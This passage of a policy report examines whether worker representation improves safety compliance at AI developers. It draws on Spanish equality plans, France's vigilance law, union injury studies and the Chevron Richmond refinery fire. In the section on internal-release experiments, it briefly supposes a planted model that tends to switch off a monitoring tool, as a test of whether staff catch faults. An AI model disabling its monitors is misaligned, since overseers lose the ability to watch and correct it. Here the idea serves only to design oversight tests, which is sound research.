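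AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey open to any employee of six leading developers. It covers which concerns staff could raise, what stops them from doing so and how companies handle the reports. AIWI plans to publish the findings, but none appear to be public yet. They will be useful for designing whistleblower channels, but weaker evidence of whether most staff want slower releases, because respondents choose to take part and need not name their employer, and the announced topics do not include the pace of development.

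### Electing people for safety alone

This evidence at least shows that AI staff do not have a single view. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that staff usually have less reason than company leaders to maximise the share price at all costs, and less pride at stake in changing their minds. It suggests that staff press for an elected board seat and for formal bodies, such as works councils, to advise executives. But it concedes that the line between worker and owner is blurred at AI companies, where a leading researcher can earn $5 million or more a year.

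The voting system matters because staff disagree. Suppose weakening the safety plan requires approval from six of nine staff representatives. If 55% of staff favour speed and elect all nine by simple majority, the cautious minority has no vote on the change. Under proportional voting, 40% of voters could win four seats, enough to block it.

Electing safety representatives separately from any union that negotiates pay would address the fear that a union might trade testing time for other benefits. Candidates would have to tell voters their views on testing, and once elected they would have no power over wages. Voters would still own shares, but a statute could at least require representatives to exchange theirs for a fixed sum while they served, so that they gained nothing from an early release.

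Sceptics also have to explain how representatives who favour speed would make matters worse. If the company needs consent only to weaken its safety plan, representatives who always agree with management leave the plan as management would have written it anyway. The harm would be less direct. Staff approval of a plan may reassure regulators who ought to be suspicious, and an organised workforce that wanted speed could help its employer lobby against stricter laws.

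### How to find out

A confidential survey of all staff would settle much of this. The developers would give an independent body their full staff lists so that it could calculate the response rate, but they would never see individual answers. If 70% replied and 60% of those wanted longer tests, between 42% and 72% of all staff would want them. That range is wide, but far narrower than any estimate based on the letters.

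The survey questions would have to be specific. Nearly everyone favours safety, but fewer people may want to keep the 72-hour test when a rival is about to release a similar model. Researchers should also ask roughly how much each person holds in shares, whether she manages others, and whether she would want elected representatives to have a veto, a right to be consulted or no role. They could then check whether large shareholders do prefer speed.

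Staff would also learn about each other. Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote in an earlier open letter on military AI that pressure on their companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

Votes would be better evidence than survey answers, because staff give up nothing by answering a survey. One developer could set up an elected safety body with advisory powers and record every vote, along with management's proposal and the expected cost of delay. An outside researcher could publish the results after a year, without the confidential details. If the representatives regularly asked for more testing when it would cost them money, the objection about shares would be much weaker. If they nearly always sided with management, it would be better to give a veto to a public authority.

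## Do companies negotiate and keep the plans they owe?

No frontier developer has had to negotiate a safety plan, but every Spanish company with at least 50 workers must negotiate an equality plan, a set of measures against sex discrimination. Equality plans have four of the five features proposed for AI developers' plans. They are binding, negotiated, publicly filed and enforced by labour inspectors, but they don't require an outside audit. France requires its largest companies to publish plans about harm to other people, but gives unions a smaller role in writing them.

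### From the fiftieth worker to a signed plan

Spain's Organic Law 3/2007 originally required equality plans only from companies with more than 250 workers. A 2019 decree-law lowered the threshold to 50 in stages, ending in March 2022. *Real Decreto 901/2020*, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2020), sets out the procedure for these plans.

Suppose an engineering company finds on 30 June 2026 that it has reached 50 workers, a count that must include agency staff and treat each part-timer as one worker. It then has three months to form a negotiating committee and another year to negotiate the plan, approve it and apply to register it, so it has until the end of September 2027. Once the committee exists, the duty remains even if the company falls below 50 workers.

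Management and workers' representatives have equal weight on the committee. The works council or staff delegates normally represent the workers, and both sides may bring in outside experts, who can speak but not vote. Members have a right to the documents they need, but they must keep confidential information secret and may not use company documents for any other purpose.

The committee starts with a diagnosis of how the company hires, trains, promotes and pays people at every level. The two sides negotiate the diagnosis too, so they have to discuss what the problem is before discussing what to do about it. Spanish law goes further here than the design for AI developers described earlier, which gives representatives the company's risk assessments but no say in writing them.

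BOE's *Real Decreto 902/2020* (2020) makes a pay audit part of the diagnosis. Every company must keep a register of average pay by sex, and companies with an equality plan must also check whether their whole pay system treats women and men equally, according to the Government of Spain's *2nd National Report on the implementation of the European Social Charter* (2026). A company may face a penalty if it cannot justify a pay gap of more than 25%, according to El Periódico Mediterráneo's *Más de 10.000 empresas en España siguen incumpliendo la ley de igualdad* (2025). The audit is part of the company's own plan, and the company need not hire an independent auditor.

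The finished plan must give deadlines, indicators and resources for each measure, and a procedure for amending the plan and settling disagreements about how the company applies it. A joint committee monitors the plan and evaluates it at least twice, midway and at the end. The plan can last at most four years, and the company must revise it sooner if inspectors find it inadequate or if the workforce or working methods change substantially. Measures can be weakened or dropped during the term, depending on their effects.

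In its 2025 circular *El reto de las modificaciones de los primeros planes de igualdad*, the Balearic employers' confederation (CAEB) told members that many early equality plans would need replacing in 2026 and that companies would have to repeat every step, including the diagnosis and the pay audit.

### No representatives, or no agreement

Many companies of this size have no elected representatives. In the province of Albacete, 45% of the companies in a recent study had none, according to Europa Press' *Un 62% de las empresas albaceteñas estudiadas por el OPI*. In companies without representatives, the largest unions in the country and in the industry take the workers' seats, up to six in total. Unions that reply to the company's invitation within ten days can negotiate without those that don't. The Supreme Court ruling mentioned earlier confirmed that the employer may not fill the seats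 with workers of its own choosing.

A consultant told La Marea, a Spanish magazine, that some companies go without the legally required plan because they don't want unions inside the business, while others intend to pay the fine if they ever get one.

The law is less clear about what happens when talks fail. Article 45 of the 2007 law, as quoted by the Valencian employers' confederation CEV, requires companies to negotiate measures with workers' representatives "and, where appropriate, agree" on them. Under the 2020 decree, the company and a majority of the workers' side must both consent to an agreement. If they cannot agree, they can go to mediation or arbitration only if the committee decides to.

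The Supreme Court has interpreted the duty strictly. In September 2018 it ruled that a company could not impose its own plan just because negotiations had proved difficult, and should instead use the available ways of resolving disputes. The court allowed a provisional plan in exceptional cases, such as when the other side repeatedly blocked the talks, refused to negotiate or did not exist. The later ruling in favour of a company whose unions had not replied within ten days fits that exception.

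So Spain's deadlock rule differs from the three in the AI example. Neither side's text prevails, and no arbitrator steps in automatically. The company still owes a plan but generally cannot adopt one alone. It is exposed to action by inspectors until it reaches a deal, so most of the pressure to agree falls on the company.

The registration rules reduce that pressure. Companies must register every plan, including those adopted without agreement. The public can read the plans, and the online register, REGCON's *Registro y Depósito de Convenios Colectivos*, shows which ones the workers' representatives agreed to. Public access is useful, but a company may treat registration as approval. Europa Press' *Casi 2.000 planes de igualdad en 15 años en empresas e instituciones* reports that an equality officer at the Galician union CIG complained that the register had become a sieve because it let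 through plans without agreement.

Galician officials processed 323 plans in 2024, and the region's labour relations council lists 237 as approved, which suggests that officials do reject or return some. Until 2026, there were no national statistics on how many Spanish plans were based on an agreement. Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's *Estadística de Planes de Igualdad* (2026) scheduled the first release for 30 October 2026, which would count agreed and non-agreed plans separately. The labour ministry had been collecting the necessary forms since February 2022.

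### How many companies have a plan

In March 2025 the ministry had 23,655 registered plans, while 33,765 companies were required to have one. El Periódico Mediterráneo concluded that 30% of these companies were breaking the law. The year 2024 was the first in which a majority had registered a plan, although the duty had applied to all of them since 2022.

The 30% is only an estimate because it compares the number of plans with the number of companies. One plan can cover a whole group of companies, which would make compliance look lower than it is. Plans from small companies that did not need one would make it look higher. In Navarre, for example, the Gobierno de Navarra (2026) reported in answer to a parliamentary question that 341 of the 475 companies that owed a plan had one (71.8%), and that another 96 companies had adopted one voluntarily. Including the voluntary adopters would raise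 apparent compliance to 92% (437 of 475).

Very large companies were not always quicker. When the last deadline passed in March 2022, only five companies in the Ibex 35, the index of Spain's largest listed companies, had fully registered plans in force, according to Cinco Días' *Las empresas se atragantan con el nuevo plan de igualdad* (2022). Registration was a new requirement for many of them, so some of the others may have been renegotiating older plans.

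Spanish inspectors made 4,469 visits in 2023 to check equality plans. In 87% of cases they ordered corrections or proposed a penalty. The fines came to €2.09 million, or about €470 per visit. Many companies had a missing or defective plan, but the 87% can't be applied to Spanish companies in general, since inspectors may choose those they already suspect.

Penalties are rarer still in Navarre. Authorities penalised four companies in 2024 and three in 2025, while 134 still lacked a plan at the start of 2026. Even if all three penalties in 2025 were for a missing plan, a company without one had roughly a 2% chance of being penalised that year. Yet Europa Press' *El 71,8% de las empresas navarras obligadas cuentan ya con un plan* (2026) reported that compliance rose from 63% at the end of 2024 to 71.8% in January 2026. Fear of a fine is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

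Public money probably explains part of it. Spanish procurement law bars companies from public contracts if they are required to have an equality plan and don't have one, so a builder that depends on council contracts may lose far more than the fine. Galicia's three largest unions told Europa Press that companies usually adopt plans because the law requires it or because they want subsidies or contracts.

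Unions also look for missing plans themselves. In Castile and León, the union federation CCOO listed 230 companies without a plan. CCOO Castilla y León's follow-up report, *Informe seguimiento proyecto empresas blancas sin PI* (2025), found that 55 now had one and 20 more were negotiating. There was no comparison group, so some might have acted anyway. Of the 55, only four had workplace representatives. The others may have negotiated with outside unions, but they have few people inside the company to notice whether managers follow the plan.

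Companies find it harder to ignore an order addressed to them than a general duty. Portugal's labour inspectorate used pay data that companies already reported to identify just under 4,000 employers with a gender pay gap above 5%, and told each of them to produce a plan. The head of the inspectorate said that most were complying and that it had imposed just over 100 penalties for failing to submit a plan, according to ECO's *Maioria das empresas notificadas pela ACT já apresentou plano contra fosso salarial* (2026).

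### After registration

A registered plan can still have little effect. The CIG officer in Galicia described the application of the plans there as "nil or almost nil". The union UGT thought that companies were carrying out a high share of the measures, but mainly those that cost nothing. CCOO said that companies were meeting their objectives only modestly. Unions have reasons to criticise employers, and none of these opinions comes from a systematic count. But all three concern the same weakness, which is that a company can count a training session on equality as a completed measure without changing its pay scales.

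Workers cannot enforce a plan they don't know exists. In the Albacete study, the share of workers who knew about their employer's plan fell from 75% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, although far more companies had a plan than when the duty began. The sample covered only 53 companies, and smaller firms with newer plans may have joined it over time. Even so, a public register has not been enough to make employees aware of what their company has promised.

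The Spanish government has had similar trouble as an employer. In June 2025 it agreed with the unions on an equality plan for its own administration, but the cabinet then made further revisions, which delayed publication until November. The following March, the union CCOO complained in *Ten planes para no cumplirlos* (2026) that the ministry for digital transformation was not applying the plan.

The effect of equality plans on pay is unknown. Spain's gender pay gap fell by 1.4 percentage points in 2023, to its lowest level since 2015. The Spanish government attributes the gap to many causes and does not claim that equality plans caused the fall. The minimum wage had been rising quickly, which helps women more because they hold more of the lowest-paid jobs.

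The phased deadlines would allow a better test. Companies with 151 to 250 workers needed a plan by March 2020, and those with 101 to 150 by March 2021, according to a guide from the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social. Researchers could check whether the pay gap narrowed first in the larger companies and then in the smaller ones. That pattern would show only that planning helped, so they would also need to compare agreed plans with those that companies adopted alone to see whether negotiation helped.

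### Plans for getting to work

Spain's 2025 mobility law extended negotiated planning to commuting. It requires employers to write a sustainable mobility plan for any workplace with more than 200 workers, or more than 100 on one shift. The plans must promote walking and cycling, public transport, low-emission travel and remote work, and companies must negotiate them with workers' representatives (De la Iglesia 2026, *From Mobility Plans To Boardroom Representation*).

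These plans are closer to AI safety plans in one respect, because much of the benefit goes to outsiders. If 400 people stop driving to a factory, its neighbours get cleaner air and quieter roads. The workers also have a stake because they make the journey every day, so a negotiator who wants a company bus can serve both groups. A researcher who asks for a longer test of a new model, however, gains much less personally.

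A decree-law that took effect on 22 March 2026 brought the deadline forward by a year, to 5 December 2026. That left employers only about eight and a half months, compared with the 15 months that the engineering company in the earlier example has for its equality plan. It is too early to say how many companies met the deadline, or how many did so by agreement.

### France's duty of vigilance

France's law of 27 March 2017 is mainly about people who do not work for the company that writes the plan. Parliament passed it after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom sewed clothes for Western brands. The law covers companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. They must publish a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment from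 their own activities or those of their subsidiaries, subcontractors and regular suppliers.

The plan has five parts: a map of the risks, regular checks on subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to prevent serious harm, a system for receiving alerts, and a way to monitor whether the measures work. The company must also publish a report on how it has carried out the plan.

The law guarantees unions a role in only one of the plan's five parts, the alert system. The company must set up this system "in concertation" with its representative unions. This is a form of consultation, since the company has to discuss the design with them but does not need their consent. For the rest of the plan, the law only encourages companies to work with those affected.

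No public authority approves the plans, and the government does not publish a list of the companies that owe one. Enforcement depends on unions, campaign groups and others with a legal interest. They first send the company a formal notice. If it has not complied after three months, they can ask a court to order compliance, with a penalty for each day of delay. Victims can also sue for harm that a proper plan would have prevented. Parliament had included fines, but the Constitutional Council struck them out because the duties were too vague to punish companies for breaching.

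### A union takes La Poste to court

The first judgment on the content of a vigilance plan came from a lawsuit. SUD PTT, a union of postal and telecoms workers, sued the publicly owned postal group La Poste in 2021. It was concerned about conditions at subcontractors after undocumented migrants protested over their work sorting and delivering parcels for the group's subsidiaries.

On 5 December 2023 the Paris court ordered La Poste to improve its plan in four ways. La Poste had to make its risk map more specific, because readers could not tell which dangers were most serious or where they arose. It had to base its checks on subcontractors on the risks in that map. It had to discuss its alert system with the unions, because it had not shown that it had done so when designing the system. It also had to publish a real system for monitoring its measures.

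The union had also asked the judges to impose particular measures, including some against illegal subcontracting, and to make La Poste name its suppliers and subcontractors. The court refused because the law leaves the choice of measures to the company. It attached no daily penalty to its order. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the judgment on 17 June 2025.

The case shows that a union can sue over a plan that mainly protects people outside its membership, and win. Those people were still workers, with jobs much like those of the union's members. A union of AI researchers that sued over the risk of a pandemic would be taking a bigger step, although French law's broad definition of harm leaves room for such a claim.

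A court that applied the reasoning in La Poste to the vague promise of "appropriate testing" discussed earlier could order the developer to identify the dangers of early access and connect its tests to them, but it would probably not order 72 hours of testing. Negotiators or a regulator would have to set the number of hours.

### A handful of very large developers

Spain's missing plans are weak evidence about frontier AI. Inspectors cannot easily watch 33,765 companies, but a regulator could check in a morning whether each of a handful of developers had filed its plan. It could also write to each developer by name, as Portugal did. Developers could easily file on time, so the regulator would learn almost nothing about their conduct from whether they did.

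Empty measures are more likely to recur at AI developers. Spanish companies seem to prefer promises that cost nothing, and La Poste, which has far more lawyers than a company of 50 people, published a risk map too vague to be useful. AI developers have the same reason to be vague. It would help to require a deadline, an indicator and a named person for each measure, as Spain formally does, and to have an outsider check the measures, which Spain does not do.

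Equality plans are also easier for workers to judge. A negotiator can check the pay register each year to see whether women earn less than men in the same job. At an AI developer, as at a chemical plant, a year without an accident is weak evidence that the precautions are good, so staff representatives would need more technical help than a Spanish committee usually has.

Spain's rule that outside union officials negotiate when a company has no worker representatives would work badly at an AI developer. Few AI staff belong to a union, so outside officials would take the seats. They could learn to read a pay audit in a few days, but they may never have used an unreleased model. Because so few companies are involved, a statute could provide for an election at each one first and bring in outside unions only if nobody stood.

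The French and Spanish staff thresholds would need replacing. Anthropic falls well below France's worldwide threshold of 10,000 staff, and a developer with a few hundred employees could train a dangerous model. Computing power and spending are better measures. Spain's treatment of temporary staff would transfer more easily. Agency workers count towards the threshold, and the plan of the company that uses them also protects them. A similar rule could cover contractors who test AI models, while the French approach to suppliers could cover data workers employed by other companies.

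Neither country's procedure is fast enough for AI developers. Fifteen months is a reasonable time to study a company's pay, but a developer could release several models in that time. The La Poste case took about three and a half years from lawsuit to appeal judgment, by which time any model at issue would have been obsolete. An AI law would need a default rule that applies from the first day. It could, for example, bar wide internal use of a new model until the developer had either an agreed plan or an arbitrator's ruling. Like Spain's rules, this would put pressure on the employer, and a week's delay costs a developer far more than a Spanish fine.

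## Does worker involvement make workplaces safer and more compliant?

Nobody yet knows whether Spain's negotiated equality plans have narrowed the pay gap. There is much more evidence on physical safety, because governments have counted workplace injuries and inspections for decades. It shows fairly clearly that American unions lead to more inspections and more penalties for employers. It is less clear whether they also prevent injuries.

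### Why unionised workplaces can look more dangerous

Suppose the workers at a factory suffer 20 injuries a year and report half of them, so the official record shows 10. They form a union, which persuades the company to put guards on its machines, and injuries fall to 15 a year. But the workers are now less afraid of annoying their managers and report 80% of their injuries, so the record shows 12. Recorded injuries have risen by 20% even though actual injuries have fallen by 25%.

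Workers in dangerous jobs have more reason to want a union. Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, concluded from a national survey that unions tend to form in accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. Someone who compared union and non-union workplaces at a single point in time might therefore wrongly conclude that unions cause injuries.

Other differences between workplaces can also make unions seem to improve safety more than they do. Unionised American coal mines had fewer deaths than other mines in 1978–80, but the National Research Council found that the difference disappeared once it accounted for mine size (recounted in Morantz 2013, *Coal Mine Safety*).

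Researchers can reduce these problems by counting events that employers can't easily hide, such as deaths, or by comparing workplaces that were similar before some of them unionized.

### The British claim that committees halve injuries

For years the best-known British evidence came from *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly et al., 1995), which used a 1990 survey of injuries and safety arrangements at 432 private factories. After adjusting for size, industry, region and workforce make-up, Reilly et al. estimated that factories where unions chose all the employee members of a safety committee had less than half as many injuries as those where management dealt with safety alone.

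The government's Health and Safety Commission cited the study in support of new rules on consulting workers. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, used it as evidence in *The Union Effect*. But when Nichols, Walters and Tasiran tried to reproduce the study's estimates from the same survey, most of the effect disappeared (*The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, 2004).

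| Who deals with safety | Injuries per 1,000 employees, Reilly et al. | Injuries per 1,000 employees, Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, unions choose all employee members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Safety committee, unions choose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, unions choose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

In the reanalysis, the gap between factories where management alone handled safety and those with an all-union committee shrank from 5.7 injuries per 1,000 employees to 0.6, a difference that could easily be chance. The original model had 42 variables for only 432 factories, and some of its categories contained a dozen factories or fewer, so small differences in how the two teams sorted the factories could change the results. The original estimates also fit poorly with the view that unions reduced injuries, since committees with no union-chosen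 members seemed to do better than committees with some.

Nichols and colleagues then simplified the model by combining all forms of worker involvement into one group. Factories in that group had an estimated 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees, against 3.4 where management acted alone. This 15% difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. In a 1998 survey, which covered 288 factories and defined injuries more broadly, the difference was only 0.7 from a base of 16.3.

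In 1990 only unionised workplaces had a legal right to call for a safety committee, and they may have been more likely to use it after accidents, so injuries could also have led to committees. When Nichols and colleagues corrected for this in the 1998 data, the gap widened to 26 injuries per 1,000 employees with worker involvement and 36 without. Such a correction needs a factor that affects whether a factory has a committee but is not otherwise connected with injuries. They used average pay, which is doubtful because employers may have to pay more for dangerous work.

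Other analyses of the 1998 survey contradicted one another. Fenn and Ashby, whose work Nichols and colleagues review, found more reported injuries and illnesses where workers had representation. This could mean that committees do harm, but better reporting would also raise the numbers.

Nichols and colleagues concluded that employers should not leave safety to management alone, and that the surveys could not support anything more precise. Even this slightly overstates the evidence for worker involvement, because one of their simplified estimates was not statistically significant and the other became large only after the correction.

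### Fewer deaths in unionised coal mines

Morantz had better data on American coal mines. The federal mine regulator records reported injuries at every mine each quarter, and the Department of Energy records which mines have a union. She combined these records for underground bituminous coal mines from 1993 to 2010. She also had information on each mine's coal seams, output and mining methods, so she could compare mines that worked under similar conditions.

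Unionised mines had 14–32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29–83% fewer deaths than non-unionised mines. She chose these two measures because they are the hardest for mines to under-report. But the unionised mines reported more injuries in total, as the factory in the example did once its workers felt safe enough to report them. The range for deaths is wide because fatal accidents are rare, even across a national industry over 18 years.

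The main weakness is that nobody assigned unions to mines at random. A company that has long accepted a union may also run its mines differently in ways that government records do not capture. Studies of the 1970s also found no such benefit, and some found more injuries at union mines. Morantz points out that those studies used poorer injury reports and cruder statistical methods. She adds that unions may have had little time for safety because of constant conflict, including 414 strikes at bituminous mines in 1978 alone. The union may also have become better at safety work as it learned to use the regulator's procedures.

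By then, the United Mine Workers was an unusually well-equipped union, with safety staff in Washington and in the regions and a committee at each mine that carried out its own inspections. In extreme cases, its agreement with the coal companies let a committee shut down a dangerous section of a mine, a power that few safety committees elsewhere have.

### Unions that barely won

In the United States, workers usually gain a union by winning an election, and narrow results create something close to an experiment. A union that gets 51 of 100 votes gains the right to bargain while one that gets 49 does not, even though the two workplaces may have been nearly identical before the vote.

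Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, applied this idea to 31,052 private workplaces that held a first union election between 1985 and 2009. They matched each one to OSHA's records of inspections before and after the vote. Their basic equation was

*Y* = *τD* + *f*(*X*) + controls + error

where *Y* is an outcome such as inspections per year, *X* is the union's share of the vote and *D* is 1 if the union won and 0 if it lost. The function *f* lets the outcome change gradually as support for the union rises. The number of interest is *τ*, the sudden jump at 50%. If nothing else changes suddenly at 50%, the union's victory must have caused the jump.

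A narrow union victory led to 7.2 more inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, an increase equal to about a quarter of the sample average. During inspections, a union representative was 27 percentage points more likely to accompany the inspector. OSHA found 2.2 more violations a year per 100 workplaces. Penalties rose by an average of $139 a year per workplace, though this estimate is less certain.

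Those estimates probably understate the effect of an established union, because only about half of the unions that win an election sign a first contract. If all the additional inspections took place at workplaces with a contract, the effect there would be roughly 14 per 1,000. The estimates also come from workplaces where staff were evenly divided, and a union with 80% support might behave differently.

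The design's one visible flaw is that the distribution of vote shares jumps at the 50% threshold, where it should be smooth, perhaps because unions and employers change some very close results through legal challenges after the count. However, workplaces on either side of the threshold had similar inspection records before the vote, and the results were much the same when Sojourner and Yang left out the closest elections.

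Sojourner and Yang's data on injuries were much worse. OSHA's accident summaries cover only about a quarter to a third of the deaths in the official census of workplace fatalities, and a union might make an investigation more likely. The estimated effect on injuries was not statistically significant, and they had little confidence in it. They report that Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2018) used the same kind of comparison with better accident data and found no effect of unions on accident rates.

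This result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that unions make work safer. But a real fall in accidents may have offset a rise in reporting, and unions without a contract could hardly have changed much. The additional inspections may also have gone to workplaces where they did little good. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) note that in their earlier work, inspections with penalties reduced injuries mainly at small non-union factories, and not at those with more than 250 workers.

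The contrast with coal may reflect a difference in workers' power. Coal miners had a strong national union, a far more active regulator and, in extreme cases, a right to close part of the mine. Workers whose union has just won 51% of the vote may have none of these.

### How unions change enforcement

American law lets any employee call an inspector, but Weil (2004), in *Individual Rights and Collective Agents*, uses a simple model to explain why workers might still need a union to do so. In the model, an employee complains if her own benefit from fixing the problem outweighs the burdens of complaining, which include finding out what the law requires and risking retaliation. Her colleagues would benefit too, but she has no reason to count their gains.

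For example, suppose 50 people breathe solvent fumes, and better ventilation would be worth $200 to each of them. Any one of them would lose the equivalent of $1,000 in time and risk by complaining, so nobody complains, although the ventilation is worth $10,000 to the group. A union considers the benefit to all 50. It also makes complaining quicker and less risky, because its staff already know the rules and its contract may restrict dismissals.

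The evidence from close union elections supports this account well. The whole increase in inspections came from complaints, while the number of inspections OSHA scheduled itself did not change. If unions had formed at workplaces OSHA already considered dangerous, scheduled inspections should have risen as well.

Weil's earlier study of factories in 1985, *Enforcing OSHA* (1991), found that unionised workplaces were more likely to be inspected, faced higher penalties, and had more inspections in which a workers' representative took part. However, he compared all unionised factories with all others, so differences in how dangerous they were could have explained part of the gap. The evidence from close elections makes that explanation much less likely.

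It is less clear how much representatives achieve by accompanying an inspector. They can point out a machine that managers would rather skip, or say that the floor was cleaned just before the inspection. Sojourner and Yang found that violations were somewhat more numerous or more serious even after allowing for the number of inspections, but the result was only weakly significant.

Evidence that unionised workers are better at noticing hazards is indirect. Unions sometimes file complaints to pressure an employer during pay talks or a strike. If most of the additional complaints had been made for this reason, inspectors would probably have found violations less often, but the share of inspections that found one hardly changed. The unions' complaints therefore seem to have been about as well founded as other complaints.

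Protection from punishment may make workers more willing to take part in workplace safety. In a 1989 government survey that Weil cites, many OSHA inspectors believed that workers took little part because they did not know their rights and feared reprisals. A union can change both, so the effect of protection alone is hard to isolate.

There is least evidence on whether worker representatives resist pressure to cut corners. Such resistance matters most for the 72-hour test of a new AI model, because anyone can see without an inspector's help that a 30-hour test is too short. The lower death rate in union coal mines is consistent with committees using their power to stop dangerous work, but comparing union and non-union mines cannot separate the effect of that power from the effects of everything else a union does.

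More enforcement does not always mean more compliance. Weil's review of American labour laws finds that unionised employers were more likely to comply with specific OSHA standards. It also finds that unions made lawsuits more likely under the law requiring advance notice of mass layoffs, but did not make employers more likely to give notice. People can sue over a missing notice only after the employer has broken the law.

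### Committees without a union

Oregon made safety committees compulsory in 1991, which let Weil test whether a committee can substitute for a union. The 2015 edition of the Oregon Revised Statutes (*Rules for ORS 654.176; contents*) requires committees to have equal numbers of managers and employees. The employee members volunteer or are elected by their colleagues, and the employer must pay them for their time and keep written records of each meeting. Oregon OSHA's current rule, *Safety Committees and Safety Meetings*, allows employers in some cases to hold safety meetings instead.

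Weil compared inspection results from the two years before the change with those from the two years after. Enforcement became considerably stronger at unionised workplaces but only slightly stronger at others, so the committees widened the gap between them. Committees seem to be most useful to workers who already have a union to support them.

Oregon also added 73 positions to its safety agency as part of the same reform, which could have strengthened enforcement even without committees. The added staff explain the wider gap less well, although unions may have been quicker to use the new inspectors. The study measured enforcement, not injuries.

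Large non-union workplaces were an exception, and committees there made an appreciable difference. Weil suggests that a committee's success may depend on staff turnover, skill and education as well as workplace size. This is moderately encouraging for frontier developers, which are large, mostly non-union and have highly educated staff. But an Oregon committee could call on a state inspector who knew what a safe workplace should look like.

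Even a union does not guarantee that a committee works as the law intends. Walters and Nichols (2006), in *Representation and consultation on health and safety in chemicals*, studied five cases in the British chemical industry, where they expected favourable conditions. They thought that joint arrangements improved safety, but in all five cases workers' representatives did less than the regulations intended. Much depended on whether managers were able and willing to involve them. Five cases cannot show how common the problem is, but they suggest that a developer could hold every required meeting and still ignore its staff.

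### What would carry over to AI developers

The best-supported benefit of unions depends on there being an inspector they can call. OSHA has written standards, and its inspectors can enter a workplace and order changes. California has no comparable inspectors for AI developers. Where a law requires annual audits, as Illinois's will, legislators who wanted to copy what works in American factories could let staff representatives call in the auditor between annual visits and accompany the auditor during visits.

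The people at risk are different, too. In Weil's model, a union makes up for each worker's neglect of her colleagues' interests, but the model counts only benefits to workers. In the earlier example of a month's delay to a new model, the added safety would be worth about $500 in total to the 4,000 employees and $1 billion to the public. A union that demanded the delay would be acting almost entirely for outsiders, unlike a factory union that demands better ventilation for its members. The injury studies never tested whether unions act for outsiders. The next section covers refineries and oil platforms, where an accident can harm both workers and their neighbours.

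AI disasters would also be too rare to count in the way Morantz counted deaths in mines. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and staff representatives would halve that risk. With representatives, the chance of a decade without a disaster would be 61%, compared with 37% otherwise. Because the first figure is less than twice the second, a decade without a disaster would be only weak evidence that representatives reduce the risk.

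### An experiment with internal releases

Researchers could learn much sooner by measuring whether developers follow their plans. Developers release updated models to their own staff many times a year. An independent body could choose half of those releases at random and give an elected worker representative full access to the testing and the right to object before the model went into wider use.

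A study's main outcome should be whether the developer broke any clause of its plan, as shown by access logs and test records. Counting complaints would repeat the mistake in the injury studies, because representatives might encourage colleagues to report breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

If developers broke a clause in 30% of ordinary releases and 15% of those with a representative, researchers would need about 120 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six developers that each made 20 internal releases a year could supply all 240 in two years. The experiment might understate the effect, since managers who became more careful during a release with a representative could stay careful during later releases without one.

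The experiment should also test whether staff catch serious problems, because a company can follow its plan and still fail to prevent a disaster. The independent body could occasionally swap in a model with a deliberate fault, such as a tendency to switch off a monitoring tool, in a sealed test environment. Researchers would record who noticed the fault, whom they told and whether managers delayed the release. This would help them tell whether staff failed to notice a danger, were unwilling to report it or were unable to stop the work.

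A representative is also an extra tester, and any competent tester might find more faults. A third group of releases should therefore get an extra tester chosen by management, with the same skills and access as the representative. If this group did as well as the group with representatives, the developer would need more testers, but the case for electing them would have to rest on something other than safety.

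## Can workers help prevent disasters that harm outsiders?

On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's oil refinery in Richmond, California. Hot oil escaped, formed a cloud of vapour around nineteen employees and caught fire about two minutes later. All nineteen survived, and six employees had minor injuries. Over the following weeks, about 15,000 people from the surrounding towns sought medical treatment for problems such as chest pain and shortness of breath, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

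Severe AI risk resembles industrial accidents more than ordinary workplace injuries, because in both cases one company's mistake can harm people who have no connection with it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) describes what employees knew about the pipe, what they recommended and why work continued.

### Ten years of warnings about one pipe

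Sulphur in crude oil corrodes hot steel. Steel with very little silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more, so two sections of the same pipe can thin at very different rates. A refinery has to measure every section or replace the pipe with steel that contains more chromium.

In August 2002 a Richmond employee worked out that one line was running hotter than before and would corrode faster. An inspector followed up and found corrosion in the 52-inch section that burst ten years later. The section was not an official measuring point, so under company guidelines the finding went into a file of notes instead of the main inspection data. The inspector recommended replacing the pipe with more resistant steel at the next major shutdown, in 2007.

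A planning team chose the jobs for each shutdown. It decided against replacing the pipe because the pipe seemed thick enough in the main data, which came from fittings that happened to be rich in silicon. Nobody inspected the corroded section again.

The warnings continued in 2006, when a team of five specialists recommended continuous monitoring of the whole line. The unit's manager agreed, but the refinery fitted experimental sensors to only a small part of it, and nobody measured the rest by hand when the sensors proved unreliable. In 2009 Chevron's central engineering company advised refineries to check every section of such pipes. Richmond's reliability department considered this important but had no budget for it, so staff asked for a new pipe instead. The planning team refused again before the 2011 shutdown. During that shutdown the refinery replaced part of a connected 12-inch pipe,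 of the same age and material, because it was too thin to keep, but left the 8-inch pipe in service.

The planning team was following the refinery's rules, which required data showing that a job was necessary. Staff wanted the inspections so they could collect that data. They could have appealed to the unit's manager, but none did. No senior manager was responsible for acting on the specialists' advice.

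This is strong evidence that employees can know about a danger to the public years in advance. It is weaker evidence that elected representatives would help, because the warnings came from inspectors, metallurgists and engineers doing their ordinary jobs. Management heard the warnings but did not have to act on them. The specialists never made an appeal, though an elected representative with a seat on the planning team might have.

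### Why nobody stopped the work

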